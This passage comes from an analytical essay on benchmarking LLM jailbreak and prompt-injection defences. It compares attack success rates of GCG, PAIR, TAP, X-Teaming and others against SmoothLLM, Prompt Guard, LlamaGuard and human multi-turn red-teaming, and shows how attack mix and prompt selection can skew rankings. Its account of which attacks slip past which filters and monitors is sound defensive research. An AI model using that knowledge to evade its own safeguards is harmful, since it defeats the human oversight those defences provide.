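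In the original 2023 experiments, GCG's success rate fell below 1% when SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters by inserting new ones or altering a continuous stretch. When Wang and colleagues swapped 10% of the characters, the effect was smaller but still large, with GCG's success rate falling from 89% to 14% on Vicuna and from 13% to 2% on Llama-3-8B. The success rate of AutoDAN, which makes readable prompts, fell only from 66% to 52% on Vicuna. DrAttack's fell from 78% to 41%, a larger drop than one would expect if only gibberish prompts were fragile. Its prompts may depend on a precise arrangement of their parts.

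SmoothLLM seems to raise ActorAttack's success rate from 24% to 88% on Vicuna and from 23% to 89% on Llama-3-8B, which looks wrong. ActorAttack's prompts are fixed, so the increase can't come from a luckier run of the attack, and it's hard to see why typos would make two different models nearly four times as compliant. A fault in how the defence handles conversations, or in the judging, seems more likely. The Llama-3-8B figure alone is enough to put SmoothLLM last in the study's average for that model.

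Pratap and colleagues tested SmoothLLM on their 100 fluent jailbreaks, using ten copies of each prompt with 10% of the characters swapped. The mean success rate across six models was 13.3% without the defence and 15.2% with it. Four of the models had refused all 100 prompts without the defence, so it could lower the rate only for Phi-4 and Granite 4.1. Granite's rate fell from 56% to 49%, which was not statistically significant, and Phi-4's rose from 24% to 38%.

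The paper concludes that the defence caused the increase on Phi-4, but its own perplexity results make this doubtful. The perplexity filter flagged nothing, so it could not have changed any outcome. Yet the attack success rate on Phi-4 was 11% with the filter, 13 points lower than with no defence, and Gemma, which had refused every prompt with no defence, answered 5% of them. Shifts of this size evidently occur without any intervention. The data support the weaker claim that SmoothLLM gave no measurable protection against these prompts.

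### Safety training against one generator

Developers can also train a model on attacks directly. Mazeika and colleagues did this in 2024 with R2D2, a defence published alongside HarmBench. While fine-tuning a model, they kept a pool of GCG suffixes and continued to improve them against the model's current version. The training pushed the model away from the compliant opening that GCG aims for and towards a refusal.

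GCG prompts share a regular form, a plainly stated goal followed by an optimised suffix. PAIR and TAP prompts have neither part, and Mazeika and colleagues found R2D2 much harder to break with GCG than with PAIR or TAP. HarmBench also favoured R2D2, because nearly half of the benchmark's text methods optimise tokens much as GCG does. R2D2 may still have learned something general about harmful requests, but only separate results for unfamiliar attacks can show how much.

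### Classifiers that recognise known templates

Prompt Guard is a small classifier from Meta with 86 million parameters. It was again strong on JailbreakHub and weak on TAP when Wang and colleagues used Vicuna as the target. In that test, it also let through just 3% of the prompts from LLM-Fuzzer, which starts from human-written templates, but 99% of the DrAttack prompts and nearly all of the Bengali and multi-turn ones.

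Chu and colleagues attribute this pattern to whether an attack starts from an existing jailbreak, which they call an initial seed. Attacks with a seed tend to produce similarly worded prompts, and a classifier that recognises the wording can stop nearly all of them. The table gives the attacks' average success rates, in per cent, with no defence, Prompt Guard, the perplexity filter, and all eight defences at once. AIM is a popular template from Jailbreak Chat. LAA runs a random search on top of a template. COLD and GCG both use the target model's gradients, but COLD aims for fluent text.

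| Attack | Starts from a known jailbreak? | No defence | Prompt Guard | Perplexity filter | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | It is one | 62 | 0 | 62 | 0 |
| LAA | Yes | 87 | 0 | 87 | 0 |
| AutoDAN | Yes | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| GCG | No | 57 | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| COLD | No | 45 | 39 | 45 | 17 |
| PAIR | No | 64 | 56 | 64 | 16 |
| TAP | No | 65 | 59 | 65 | 19 |
| DrAttack | No | 63 | 57 | 63 | 36 |

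LAA is the strongest attack on undefended models but useless against Prompt Guard. Prompt Guard lowers the success rates of PAIR and TAP by only 8 and 6 percentage points, and both remain above 15% even against all eight defences. A developer who tested Prompt Guard only on LAA, AutoDAN and popular templates would think it had solved the problem.

GCG does not fit the explanation, because it uses no seed and Prompt Guard still stops most of its prompts. Prompt Guard has probably learned to recognise gibberish as well as templates. Success rates show which prompts it catches, but not which features it uses to detect them.

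A defence's design also doesn't always predict where it will work. Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If one of the deletions removes the whole adversarial suffix, the filter checks the harmful request alone, so the defence should work well against GCG. But in the experiments of Chu and colleagues, it reduced GCG's success rate only from 57% to 46%, while LAA's fell from 87% to 6% and AIM's from 62% to 3%. Perhaps the filter detects the templates that LAA and AIM use, in which case the deletions contribute little.

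One of the eight defences, Self-Reminder, was about equally effective against every source. It adds to the prompt a reminder to behave responsibly, and it reduced every attack's success rate by 3 to 9 percentage points. A benchmark's mix of sources would hardly affect Self-Reminder's score, though it provides only slight protection.

### Human attackers with several turns

*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tests four defences, all built on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. None is specialised in any obvious way, and the paper excludes defences optimised against a particular attack, such as R2D2, "to prevent overfitting". RR and CYGNET disrupt the model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. LAT trains the model against disturbances to those activations, and DERTA trains it to refuse even partway through a harmful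 answer.

Experienced red-teamers attacked each defence through a chat interface, using 240 goals from HarmBench. One person had up to 30 minutes per goal. If the attempt only partly succeeded, a second person started afresh, and a third could try if a reviewer rejected an apparent success. The team compared the results with those of six automated single-turn attacks. The table gives success rates in per cent.

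| Defence | Best single automated attack | Any of the six automated attacks | Human red-teamers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR | 5.4 | 8.3 | 51.7 |
| LAT | 5.8 | 10.0 | 75.4 |
| DERTA | 35.0 | 68.3 | 87.9 |
| CYGNET | 0.0 | 0.0 | 70.4 |

Li and colleagues summarise their results as a red-teaming success rate of over 70% against defences with reported single-digit rates under automated attacks. In their table, this summary fits LAT and CYGNET best. Red-teamers succeeded only 52% of the time against RR, and DERTA was already weak against automated attacks. The automated figures for CYGNET come from its developers, who may have used a different system prompt.

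The ranking of the defences also changes with the source of the attacks. CYGNET looks stronger than RR against automated attacks but weaker against human ones. RR and LAT score almost the same against automated attacks but differ by 24 points against human ones.

The study is also known for its dataset of 537 conversations, which contain 2,912 prompts. These are the successful attacks left after the team removed sensitive material, so 537 is not the number of attempts. The success rates above are based on 960 combinations of goal and defence.

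Three things could explain the red-teamers' much greater success: they were human, they could use several turns, and they put in a good deal of effort. The study varies all three together, with no condition that limited people to one turn or allowed a program several. About 92% of the successful HarmBench attacks took more than one turn, but the other 8% do not give a single-turn success rate, because nobody was trying to succeed in one turn.

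Pratap and colleagues also ran four-turn attacks that spread a harmful goal over several messages, with a monitor reading the conversation after each turn. The four models that had refused all 100 single-turn prompts gave harmful answers in 5% to 76% of these conversations, and the monitor missed 88% of the successful attacks across all six models. No red-teamer was revising these prompts to suit the defence, so the extra turns probably matter in themselves. But the single-turn and multi-turn prompts were different sets, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

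The effort behind an attack also seems to matter. On Llama-3-8B without a guardrail, Wang and colleagues measured a success rate of 23% for ActorAttack's fixed conversations and 91% for X-Teaming, which revises its attack during the conversation. TAP also revises its prompts but uses only one turn, and it reached 13% on the same 100 goals as X-Teaming. An automated attack can therefore succeed very often without a human author if it has several turns and can respond to the target. None of these studies ran X-Teaming against RR or LAT, so it might do worse against them than the red-teamers did.

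The red-teamers' comments suggest that they were good at noticing when a tactic that had worked on one defence failed on another, and at changing their approach. This skill has more to do with adapting than with writing, and a program can adapt too. The gap between the human and automated results is therefore better evidence about the effects of multiple turns and adaptation than about the effect of human writing. A cleaner experiment would test both human and automated attackers in single-turn and multi-turn attacks, with the same goals, defences and number of queries. Li and colleagues suggest that future work limit red-teamers to one turn.

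Lenient judging does not explain the gap. A human attack counted as a success only if it passed human review and then a GPT-4o classifier, which rejected 6% to 12% of the attacks that reviewers had accepted, depending on the defence.

### Specialised defences as layers

A developer might reply that a perplexity filter that stops only GCG could still be worth having if other defences stop the other attacks. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the filter added negligible delay and had the lowest false-positive rate of 13 guardrail configurations on the harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench. It does, however, keep a 7-billion-parameter model in memory.

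Combining all eight defences clearly helped, which supports this reply up to a point. In the evaluation by Chu and colleagues, the best single defence left success rates of 33% for PAIR, 35% for TAP and 9% for GCG. All eight together reduced these to 16%, 19% and 2%.

Combining the eight defences helps less than it would if they blocked attacks independently of one another. In that case, the single-defence results would imply combined attack success rates of about 5% for PAIR and 9% for TAP, though these estimates are rough because the published figures are averages over models. The actual rates are two to three times as high, so the defences tend to miss the same attacks. Some of the remaining successes may also be answers to questions that break no policy, which a good defence should let through.

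A layer can also be redundant. On Vicuna, GuardReasoner let through no GCG prompts when it screened inputs, so a perplexity filter in front of it would have prevented no further GCG attacks, though it could save the time spent running the slower classifier on them.

To show that a specialised layer is worth keeping, a developer would have to test the full set of defences with and without it, separately for each attack source. Chu and colleagues tested each defence alone and then all of them together, which doesn't show how much any one layer adds to the rest. The developer would also need the combined false-positive rate, because eight layers that each block 1% of harmless prompts will together block nearly 8% if their mistakes are independent. If there is a fixed limit on false positives, the developer has to compare adding a narrow layer with lowering the threshold on a broader one.

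How much a defence helps also depends on what other attacks are available. A perplexity filter makes GCG much less useful, but an attacker can switch to fluent prompts, and LAA, PAIR and TAP all had higher average success rates than GCG on undefended models. The filter therefore makes attacks harder only to the extent that the other layers stop fluent prompts.

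## How the mix of sources decides the ranking

A leaderboard usually combines a defence's results on different attack sources into one number, most often a weighted average. Suppose source *k* supplies a share *w*ₖ of the prompts, and a defence detects a share *s*ₖ of the prompts from that source. The overall score is

S = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ,

where the weights add up to 1. If A and B are two defences tested on the same prompts, the gap between them is

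S(A) − S(B) = Σ *w*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *d*ₖ is A's detection rate on source *k* minus B's.

If every *d*ₖ is positive, A leads under any weights. If some are positive and some negative, the weights decide. With two sources the tipping point is easy to find. Let A lead by *a* points on one source and B lead by *b* points on the other, and let *w* be the share of the source that A is better at. The scores are equal when *wa* = (1 − *w*)*b*, so A comes first if *w* is greater than

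*w*\* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

A defence with a very large lead on one kind of prompt therefore needs only a modest share of such prompts to win overall.

### A crossover between two classifiers

Fomin tested two of Meta's classifiers on several categories of malicious input. PromptGuard 2, the successor to Prompt Guard, detected 36.7% of plain harmful requests and 48.5% of jailbreaks. LlamaGuard, a larger model that specialises in harmful content, detected 97.4% of the harmful requests and 28.9% of the jailbreaks. LlamaGuard therefore leads by 60.7 points on harmful requests and trails by 19.6 points on jailbreaks, so in a benchmark that mixes the two, it ranks first only if harmful requests make up more than about 24% of the prompts (19.6/(60.7 + 19.6)).

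| Share of plain harmful requests | PromptGuard 2 | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| 24.4% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 63.2% |

The datasets that Fomin used for these categories contain 920 harmful requests and about 3,030 jailbreaks, so harmful requests make up 23% of the total. Pooling all the prompts would put PromptGuard 2 ahead by about one point, whereas averaging the two category scores would put LlamaGuard ahead by more than 20 points.

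LlamaGuard does better than PromptGuard 2 only on harmful requests. PromptGuard 2 detects more of the indirect injections, the attempts to extract a password and the prompts from mixed datasets. If these three categories and jailbreaks split the remaining prompts equally, harmful requests would have to make up about 35% of the benchmark for LlamaGuard to lead.

These are categories of attack, not generators, and each category is a mixture. Fomin also built a probe, a detector that reads a language model's internal activations. It detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Its score of 69.7% for the whole category depends on the relative sizes of the two datasets.

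The classifiers also have different false-positive rates, 0.4% for PromptGuard 2 and 3.0% for LlamaGuard. Lowering PromptGuard 2's threshold until it also flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts could only raise its detection rates. That would widen its lead on jailbreaks and narrow its deficit on harmful requests, so the crossover at equal false-positive rates is probably higher than 24%.

An appendix to Fomin's paper compares detectors at equal false-positive rates, but only the probe against each of the others. Which detector leads can still depend on the mix. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe detects 45.8% of harmful requests and 20.4% of jailbreaks, so PromptGuard 2 beats it unless harmful requests make up more than about 76% of the mix. At 3.0%, the probe detects 63.9% of harmful requests and 55.6% of jailbreaks, and LlamaGuard beats it only if harmful requests make up more than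 about 44%.

Fomin works for Zenity, a security vendor, which is a reason to be careful with comparisons involving the probe. The paper claims in its list of contributions that probes outperform PromptGuard 2 on indirect attacks at matched false-positive rates, but in the appendix PromptGuard 2 leads, 37.3% to 20.5%.

Comparing defences at the same false-positive rate makes the result also depend on how many harmless prompts come from each source. At its default threshold, the probe wrongly flags 17.4% of emails from the Enron corpus but only 0.4% of instructions from the Dolly dataset. Its overall false-positive rate is 6.8%. Without the Enron emails, which are about a quarter of the harmless prompts, it would be about 3.4%.

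Changes in the mix can also look like progress over time. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) reports that attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses by an average of 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%, compared with 19.8 points for text systems in version 0.5. The report warns against reading the drop as better safety, because the new version has different systems, seed prompts, attacks and evaluators. Three of the new systems gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it, which pulls the average down.

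### Four ways to combine the sources

Wang and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B show how the choice of rule can affect the ranking. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, so lower is better. The averages over prompts are calculated from the published rates and the number of prompts per source. GradientCuff is a defence that looks for attacks in the gradients of the model's tendency to refuse.

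| Guardrail | Average over prompts | Average over sources | Worst source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner on input | 7.9 | 13.5 | 92.0 |
| GuardReasoner on output | 8.2 | 14.1 | 95.0 |
| GradientCuff | 8.3 | 14.8 | 64.0 |
| WildGuard on input | 8.6 | 14.3 | 96.0 |
| Prompt Guard | 10.7 | 16.3 | 91.0 |
| No guardrail | 16.1 | 23.7 | 91.0 |
| SmoothLLM | 33.0 | 30.3 | 89.3 |

Averaging over all prompts weights each source by its number of prompts. JailbreakHub supplies 1,000 of the 2,515 prompts here and gets 40% of the weight, while X-Teaming supplies 100 and gets 4%. Because these numbers reflect how many prompts each dataset had or how many the researchers chose to run, the prompts are not a fair sample of anyone's traffic, and the average can't support a claim about expected traffic.

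An average over sources weights each of the nine equally. It suits a claim about unfamiliar attacks if the sources are reasonably representative of future ones and the developers did not use them to build the defence. X-Teaming alone contributes 10.2 points of GuardReasoner's 13.5%.

The worst-source rule ranks each defence by the highest success rate that any source achieves against it. This represents an attacker who knows which source works best and uses only that one. By this rule GradientCuff moves clearly into first place, and SmoothLLM, last on both averages, comes second. SmoothLLM's second place means little, because its worst result is the suspicious one on ActorAttack, and its 85% on X-Teaming is close to GuardReasoner's 92% for a test with 100 goals.

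Success by any source counts a seed goal as lost if at least one source succeeds on it. If *y*ᵢₖ is 1 when source *k* succeeds on goal *i* and 0 otherwise, the rate over *n* goals is

(1/*n*) Σᵢ maxₖ *y*ᵢₖ.

The share of goals on which at least one source succeeds comes closest to measuring what a determined attacker could achieve by trying one method after another. It is never lower than the worst-source rate and can be much higher. Two sources that each succeed on half the goals could together succeed on anywhere from half to all of them, depending on how much their successes overlap. Against DERTA, the six automated attacks in the study by Li and colleagues together succeeded on nearly twice as many goals as the best of them alone.

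*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing machine-learning defences, recommends this rule over separate rates for each attack. It argues that statements such as "A is stronger against X, B against Y" are not useful, and that a count over all attacks can rank one defence above another. That seems right for choosing a defence against an attacker who can use every method, but a developer who wants to know which weakness to fix still needs the separate rates. Adding a source to a benchmark can't lower the any-source rate, so the rate can't be used to compare benchmarks with different numbers of sources. Calculating it also requires the same goals for every source. Wang and colleagues used the same 100 goals for six of their attacks but published only the rate for each attack, which is not enough to calculate the any-source rate.

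### Observed traffic or the worst case

Weighting attack methods by their share of observed traffic gives the score a practical meaning. If a service receives 1,000 attacks a month in known proportions, the weighted success rate times 1,000 is the expected number of successful attacks per month. A rare method then counts for little, which is appropriate if the aim is to reduce that number. However, the calculation treats every successful attack as equally harmful, and outsiders seldom have the logs it requires. Logs may also under-represent attacks that nobody noticed.

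A deeper objection to a weighted average is that the weights depend on the defence. Attackers move away from methods that it blocks, so last month's proportions no longer apply. The worst-source score allows for this because it is the highest value the average can take, reached if every attacker switches to the source with the highest success rate.

However, a worst-case ranking scores each defence on a single source. In the data from Wang and colleagues, that source is X-Teaming for every guardrail except SmoothLLM, and nine of the 13 configurations have a higher worst-source rate than the model with no guardrail. The higher rates are probably due to chance rather than harm done by the guardrails, since X-Teaming, like TAP, writes new prompts on each run. Defences for image classifiers pose a similar problem. *MultiRobustBench* (2023) compares 16 of them and finds that every one loses much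 of its accuracy under some attacks. A worst-case ranking of such defences compares how badly each one fails and can miss real improvements against other attacks.

When nobody knows the weights, a crossover can still help. Suppose all attacks resembled either JailbreakHub or X-Teaming. GuardReasoner on input lets through 0% of the first kind and 92% of the second, against 1.6% and 64% for GradientCuff. The lead changes when X-Teaming's share is 1.6/29.6, or about 5%. A buyer may not know the exact share but may well know whether it is above 5%. (False positives matter here too. The two have similar rates on OR-Bench, but GradientCuff's 8.3% on AlpacaEval is the highest in the study.)

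*BenchScope* (2026) uses six general tests of language models to measure how often arbitrary weights decide which model ranks first. Over 10,000 random sets of weights, the top model changed in 38% of cases, and 23 different models came first at least once. When the weights were close to equal, the top model changed in 12% of cases. The choice of tests mattered more than their weights, and removing one test moved the leader to fourth place. The top models on general leaderboards have similar scores, so these percentages may not apply to a comparison of a few quite different defences.

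### How many prompts a benchmark really has

Even with agreed weights, the score for each source is an estimate. Prompts made from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one adds less information than a prompt from a new template would. The standard correction gives an effective sample size,

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ),

where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* the number per template and ρ the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If ρ is 0, every prompt counts in full. If ρ is 1, each template counts as one prompt.

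If 1,000 prompts come from 10 templates and ρ = 0.3, the denominator is 1 + 99 × 0.3 = 30.7, so the effective sample size is about 33. For a detection rate of 50%, the 95% interval widens from about ±3 points to about ±17. Ten times as many prompts from the same templates would barely narrow it, because *n*_eff can never exceed 10/0.3, which is also about 33. But 1,000 prompts from 100 templates would have an effective sample size of about 270.

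The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the true value could be much higher. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has about 45 questions for each underlying rule. Across 30 models, the average correlation between results on questions sharing a rule was 0.896. This reduced the effective sample to about 130 questions and made the error margin six times as wide as the usual calculation gives. With ρ = 0.9, the 1,000 jailbreak prompts would be equivalent to about 11 independent prompts.

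ρ also depends on the defence. A classifier that recognises templates tends to catch all of a template's prompts or none, which gives a correlation close to 1. A classifier that responds mainly to the seed goal will have a lower one. The same benchmark can therefore measure one defence much more precisely than another.

When several generators rewrite the same list of seed goals, the prompts that share a goal also form a cluster. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes a close parallel in a mathematics test whose 250 questions were translated into several languages, giving 2,500 items. Allowing for the clusters raised the test's standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error tripled.

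Sampling several responses to the same prompt creates another kind of cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses a test with failures on 4 of 328 prompts, where the testers sampled five responses to each. Treating the 1,640 responses as independent would overstate the evidence. The paper also cautions that the effective sample size is an approximation for the variance, so using it in exact probability calculations gives only a rough guide. A rough guide is still better than reporting scores with no error bar, as most of the literature has done according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations.

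### Generators as a sample

A claim about unfamiliar attacks covers generators outside the benchmark, so the generators in the benchmark are a sample, and usually a tiny one. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, use models that divide the variation in scores among its causes. NIST, which published the work, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. For attacks, that universe includes prompts from generators nobody has tested.

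Suppose a defence's true detection rate varies between generators with a standard deviation of τ, and the benchmark takes *n* independent prompts from each of *K* generators. The standard error of the average over generators is

√( τ²/*K* + σ²/(*Kn*) ),

where σ² is the variance between prompts from one generator. More prompts shrink only the second term. With τ = 20 points and five generators, the first term alone gives 20/√5, or about 9 points. The table assumes the largest possible σ, which is 50 points.

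| Generators | Prompts from each | Total prompts | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 9.2 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 50,000 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 5.0 |

Five hundred prompts from 20 generators are worth far more for this purpose than 50,000 from five.

The usual 95% interval of about two standard errors is too narrow with so few generators. *Position* (2025) argues against relying on the central limit theorem, the basis of that interval, with fewer than a few hundred data points. Student's *t* distribution accounts for estimating τ from only five values, and widens the interval from about ±18 points to ±25. It assumes that the generators' true rates follow a bell curve, which they may not. Across the nine sources of Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner's success rates have a standard deviation of about 30 points when it screens inputs, but only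 5 without X-Teaming. The standard deviation of the share of attacks that Prompt Guard lets through is about 46 points, so a τ of 20 points is not an extreme assumption.

Testing two defences on the same generators can make the comparison more precise, because a generator that is hard for both affects their scores equally. Miller recommends such paired comparisons, reasonably expecting that mostly the same questions will be hard for any two language models. Specialised defences may differ more in which generators are hard for them. If each defence has a τ of 20 points and their rates across generators have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the difference with five generators is about 9 points. With a correlation of −0.5, it is more than 15. Pairing therefore helps least when two defences have opposite strengths, which is also when the mix of generators most affects their ranking.

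The calculation treats the generators as random draws from some population, but benchmark builders choose them for their popularity, cost and available code, and some are closely related, as TAP and PAIR are. The calculation does not cover the resulting bias, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. This uncertainty matters only for claims about other generators, so someone who wants to know how a defence performs against these five can ignore τ.

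### Diversity and stability

Adding more varied sources reduces this uncertainty, but it may also make the ranking more sensitive to the weights. Zhang and Hardt found such a trade-off in tests of language and image models (*Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, 2024). They compare a benchmark to an election, with tasks as voters and models as candidates. "Cardinal" benchmarks average the scores, while "ordinal" ones combine only each task's ranking of the models.

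For ordinal benchmarks they apply Arrow's impossibility theorem. With at least three tasks and three models, and with every pattern of rankings possible, no rule can meet three conditions together:

- no single task dictates the result;
- a model that does better on every task ranks higher overall;
- the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are in the comparison.

Benchmarks that rank by the share of pairwise wins break the last condition. One of their examples, restated for defences, has nine sources. Four rank the defences A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A, and two rank them C, A, B. A and B tie with ten pairwise wins each. A fourth defence, D, is then added. B beats it on all nine sources and A beats it on only six, so B takes the lead although nothing about A or B has changed.

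Averages of scores can have a similar problem, although the theorem does not cover them. Wang and colleagues also publish a composite ranking that averages five measures: success rate, pass rate, delay, memory use and false positives. They first rescale each measure so that the best guardrail gets 1 and the worst gets 0. SmoothLLM has the worst success rate, so it sets the bottom of that scale. Removing it and rescaling would drop Llama Guard on output from second place to fourth, even though Llama Guard's own results would not change. SmoothLLM has the worst success rate only because of the suspicious ActorAttack result, so that one result probably decides second place.

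Zhang and Hardt found the trade-off empirically, in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. They measure diversity by how much the tasks disagree in their rankings, from 0 for full agreement to 1 for rankings that look random. Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce with changes that should not matter. They added weaker models to the ordinal benchmarks, and in the cardinal ones they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which keeps the expected order of the models on that task but shrinks the differences between them. This is mathematically the same as giving the task less weight.

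An attack source can lose influence on the ranking if its judge gives random verdicts on some of its prompts. A source also has little influence if all the defences score alike on it. In the Llama-3-8B results, success rates on AutoDAN range only from 0% to 3%, so it hardly affects the order. LLM-Fuzzer has the same formal weight, but success rates on it range from 0% to 50%.

Diversity and sensitivity rose together. Under two measures of rank change, their correlations were 0.96 and 0.77 for cardinal benchmarks, and 0.61 and 0.50 for ordinal ones. On OpenLLM, a varied leaderboard of 100 models, the worst reweighting moved one model by 86% of the ranking's length. When no task could lose more than half its weight, a model still moved by 45%. SuperGLUE, whose tasks are more alike, had a maximum shift of 33%.

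The sensitivity reported here is a worst case, found by searching for the most disruptive change, and ordinary differences in weights would usually have less effect. Models can also easily move many places in a ranking when many of them have nearly equal scores. None of the benchmarks ranks defences, so applying the result to attack sources is an inference. The mixture formula supports this inference, because changing the weights can reverse the order of two defences only if one does better on some sources and the other does better on others.

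A stable ranking is not necessarily a better one. Zhang and Hardt's most stable benchmark is one task copied 100 times. A set of defence tests built only from GCG prompts would be stable in the same way, and a perplexity filter would do well on it under any weighting of the prompts.

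## How the source model and the selection of successful prompts tilt a benchmark

A benchmark can favour some systems over others even if all its prompts come from one attack generator. Most generators need a model to attack while producing prompts, called the source model. Benchmark builders often discard the prompts that failed on the source model and run the rest on other models. A prompt that also succeeds on another model is said to transfer.

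*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a benchmark built from successful attacks in a public competition on indirect prompt injection. After removing duplicates, its builders sampled up to nine successful attacks for each combination of a model and an unwanted behaviour, which gave 2,679 attacks across 41 behaviours. Selection can also start before any attack has run. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, the builders screened the seed goals by how several systems responded to them.

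Benchmark builders have good reason to filter out prompts that work on no system, because those prompts cost money to run and don't help distinguish one system from another. But the model they choose for filtering affects the scores.

### Two equally safe models

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 candidate prompts, and models A and B each fail on 200 of them, independently. If a builder keeps only the 200 prompts that broke A, A has an ASR of 100% on the resulting benchmark. B fails on about 40 of the 200, so its ASR is still about 20%.

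A relative of A, such as a fine-tuned copy, will usually fall somewhere in between. Let C be a relative that also fails on 20% of the candidates, and let *r* be the correlation between its failures and A's. C's expected ASR on the benchmark is

0.2 + 0.8*r*.

With *r* = 0.5, C scores 60%. An unrelated model scores 40% and ranks as safer, even though it fails on 40% of the candidates, twice as many as C.

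Taking equal numbers of prompts from several source models reduces this penalty but doesn't remove it. If ten unrelated source models each fail on 20% of candidate prompts, each supplies a tenth of the benchmark, and all the prompts it supplies succeed against it. Its ASR is therefore 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%, compared with 20% for an equally safe model that wasn't a source. The competition's limit of nine attacks balances the sources in roughly this way, except that some models had fewer than nine successful attacks against them for a behaviour, or none. A robust model therefore contributes fewer prompts and has a smaller penalty.

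Some of A's 100% may also be luck. Models usually sample their responses at random, so a prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If every candidate had a 20% chance of breaking A on each attempt, the prompts that succeeded once would succeed only 20% of the time when run again, and the tilt would disappear. Builders can check for this by running the selected prompts on the source model again.

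### How often relatives fail on the same prompts

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how similar the failures of related models are. They started with three base models for each of 25 pretraining datasets; the three differed only in the random seed used in pretraining. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order. Each of the resulting 150 models, which had 1 billion parameters, answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times.

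For every prompt, the researchers calculated the share of each model's responses that were not refusals. They then correlated these shares between models, correcting for sampling noise. They also took the 10% of prompts that broke one model most often and checked how often these broke a second model. To exclude lucky successes, they chose the prompts using half of the first model's responses and scored that model on the other half.

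| What the two models share | Correlation | Second model's rate on the first model's worst prompts, as a fraction of the first's |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 | 0.931 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.919 |

Even a model trained on different data complied with the selected prompts only about 8% less often, a far smaller effect than in the invented example. But all 150 models had the same size and safety training, so even those that shared neither data nor pretraining run were quite similar. The fraction also depends on how readily the models comply overall. If two unrelated models each complied with 70% of all prompts, the fraction would be expected to be at least 0.7. Also, a model that doesn't refuse a prompt doesn't always give a harmful answer.

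The high correlations come partly from templates that work on almost every model and requests that almost every model refuses. Chang and colleagues estimated these general effects on HarmBench's human-jailbreak prompts and subtracted them. The gap in correlation between pairs of models that shared a pretraining run and pairs that shared only the data then grew from 0.210 to 0.525. Of 91 templates, the same one worked best on both models in 67% of pairs that shared a run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared only the data. Building a benchmark from one winning template is therefore much riskier than keeping several hundred successful prompts.

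A defence built by fine-tuning the source model could inherit nearly the whole penalty. But the near-identical pairs in this experiment differed only in the order of their safety training examples, and a new defence would normally change more than that.

### Strong and weak source models

The robustness of the source model also matters. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that diverted GPT-5 from its task also diverted other models 82.5% of the time on average. For injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the average was 39.1%.

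Some of this asymmetry arises simply because attacks succeed more often on some models than on others. If attackers divert one model on 10 tasks and another on 30, with 9 tasks in common, transfer is 90% from the first to the second and 30% from the second to the first. The high transfer from GPT-5 is more informative, because it means the attacks that broke GPT-5 were close to being a subset of those that broke weaker models. A benchmark builder who selects prompts on a strong model may therefore get a set that breaks nearly all the other models and so hardly separates them. Selecting on a weak model leaves many prompts that strong models resist.

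### How selection can flatter a defended model

A defended model can fail on prompts that the undefended model handles correctly. Suppose an undefended model fails on 400 of 1,000 candidate prompts. One developer puts an input classifier in front of it, and the combined system fails on 60. Ignoring random variation, all 60 must be among the 400, because a prompt that gets past the classifier still has to make the original model fail. Another developer retrains the model instead. The retrained model also fails on 60 prompts, but because retraining changed its behaviour, only 20 of them are among the original 400.

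Both defences have an ASR of 6% on the full set of candidate prompts. If a builder keeps only the 400 prompts that broke the undefended model, the classifier's ASR rises to 15% and the retrained model's falls to 5%. This happens because the selection removes two-thirds of the prompts that beat the retrained model but none of those that beat the classifier.

Attacks developed in other conditions can make a defended model look much weaker. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) replayed attacks from an adaptive prompt-injection challenge, unchanged, on models released after it ended. The attacks succeeded 32% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, compared with less than 5% for the attacks in two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and SEP. Against GPT-4o, the challenge attacks succeeded 58% of the time and AgentDojo's 20%. SecAlign's attack success rate was thus less than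 a quarter of GPT-4o's on AgentDojo but more than half of it on the challenge attacks.

These benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the change comes from the selection of prompts. It does show that a low ASR on one fixed set of prompts may not carry over to another, even when nobody has attacked the defended model directly.

### The precedent in language understanding

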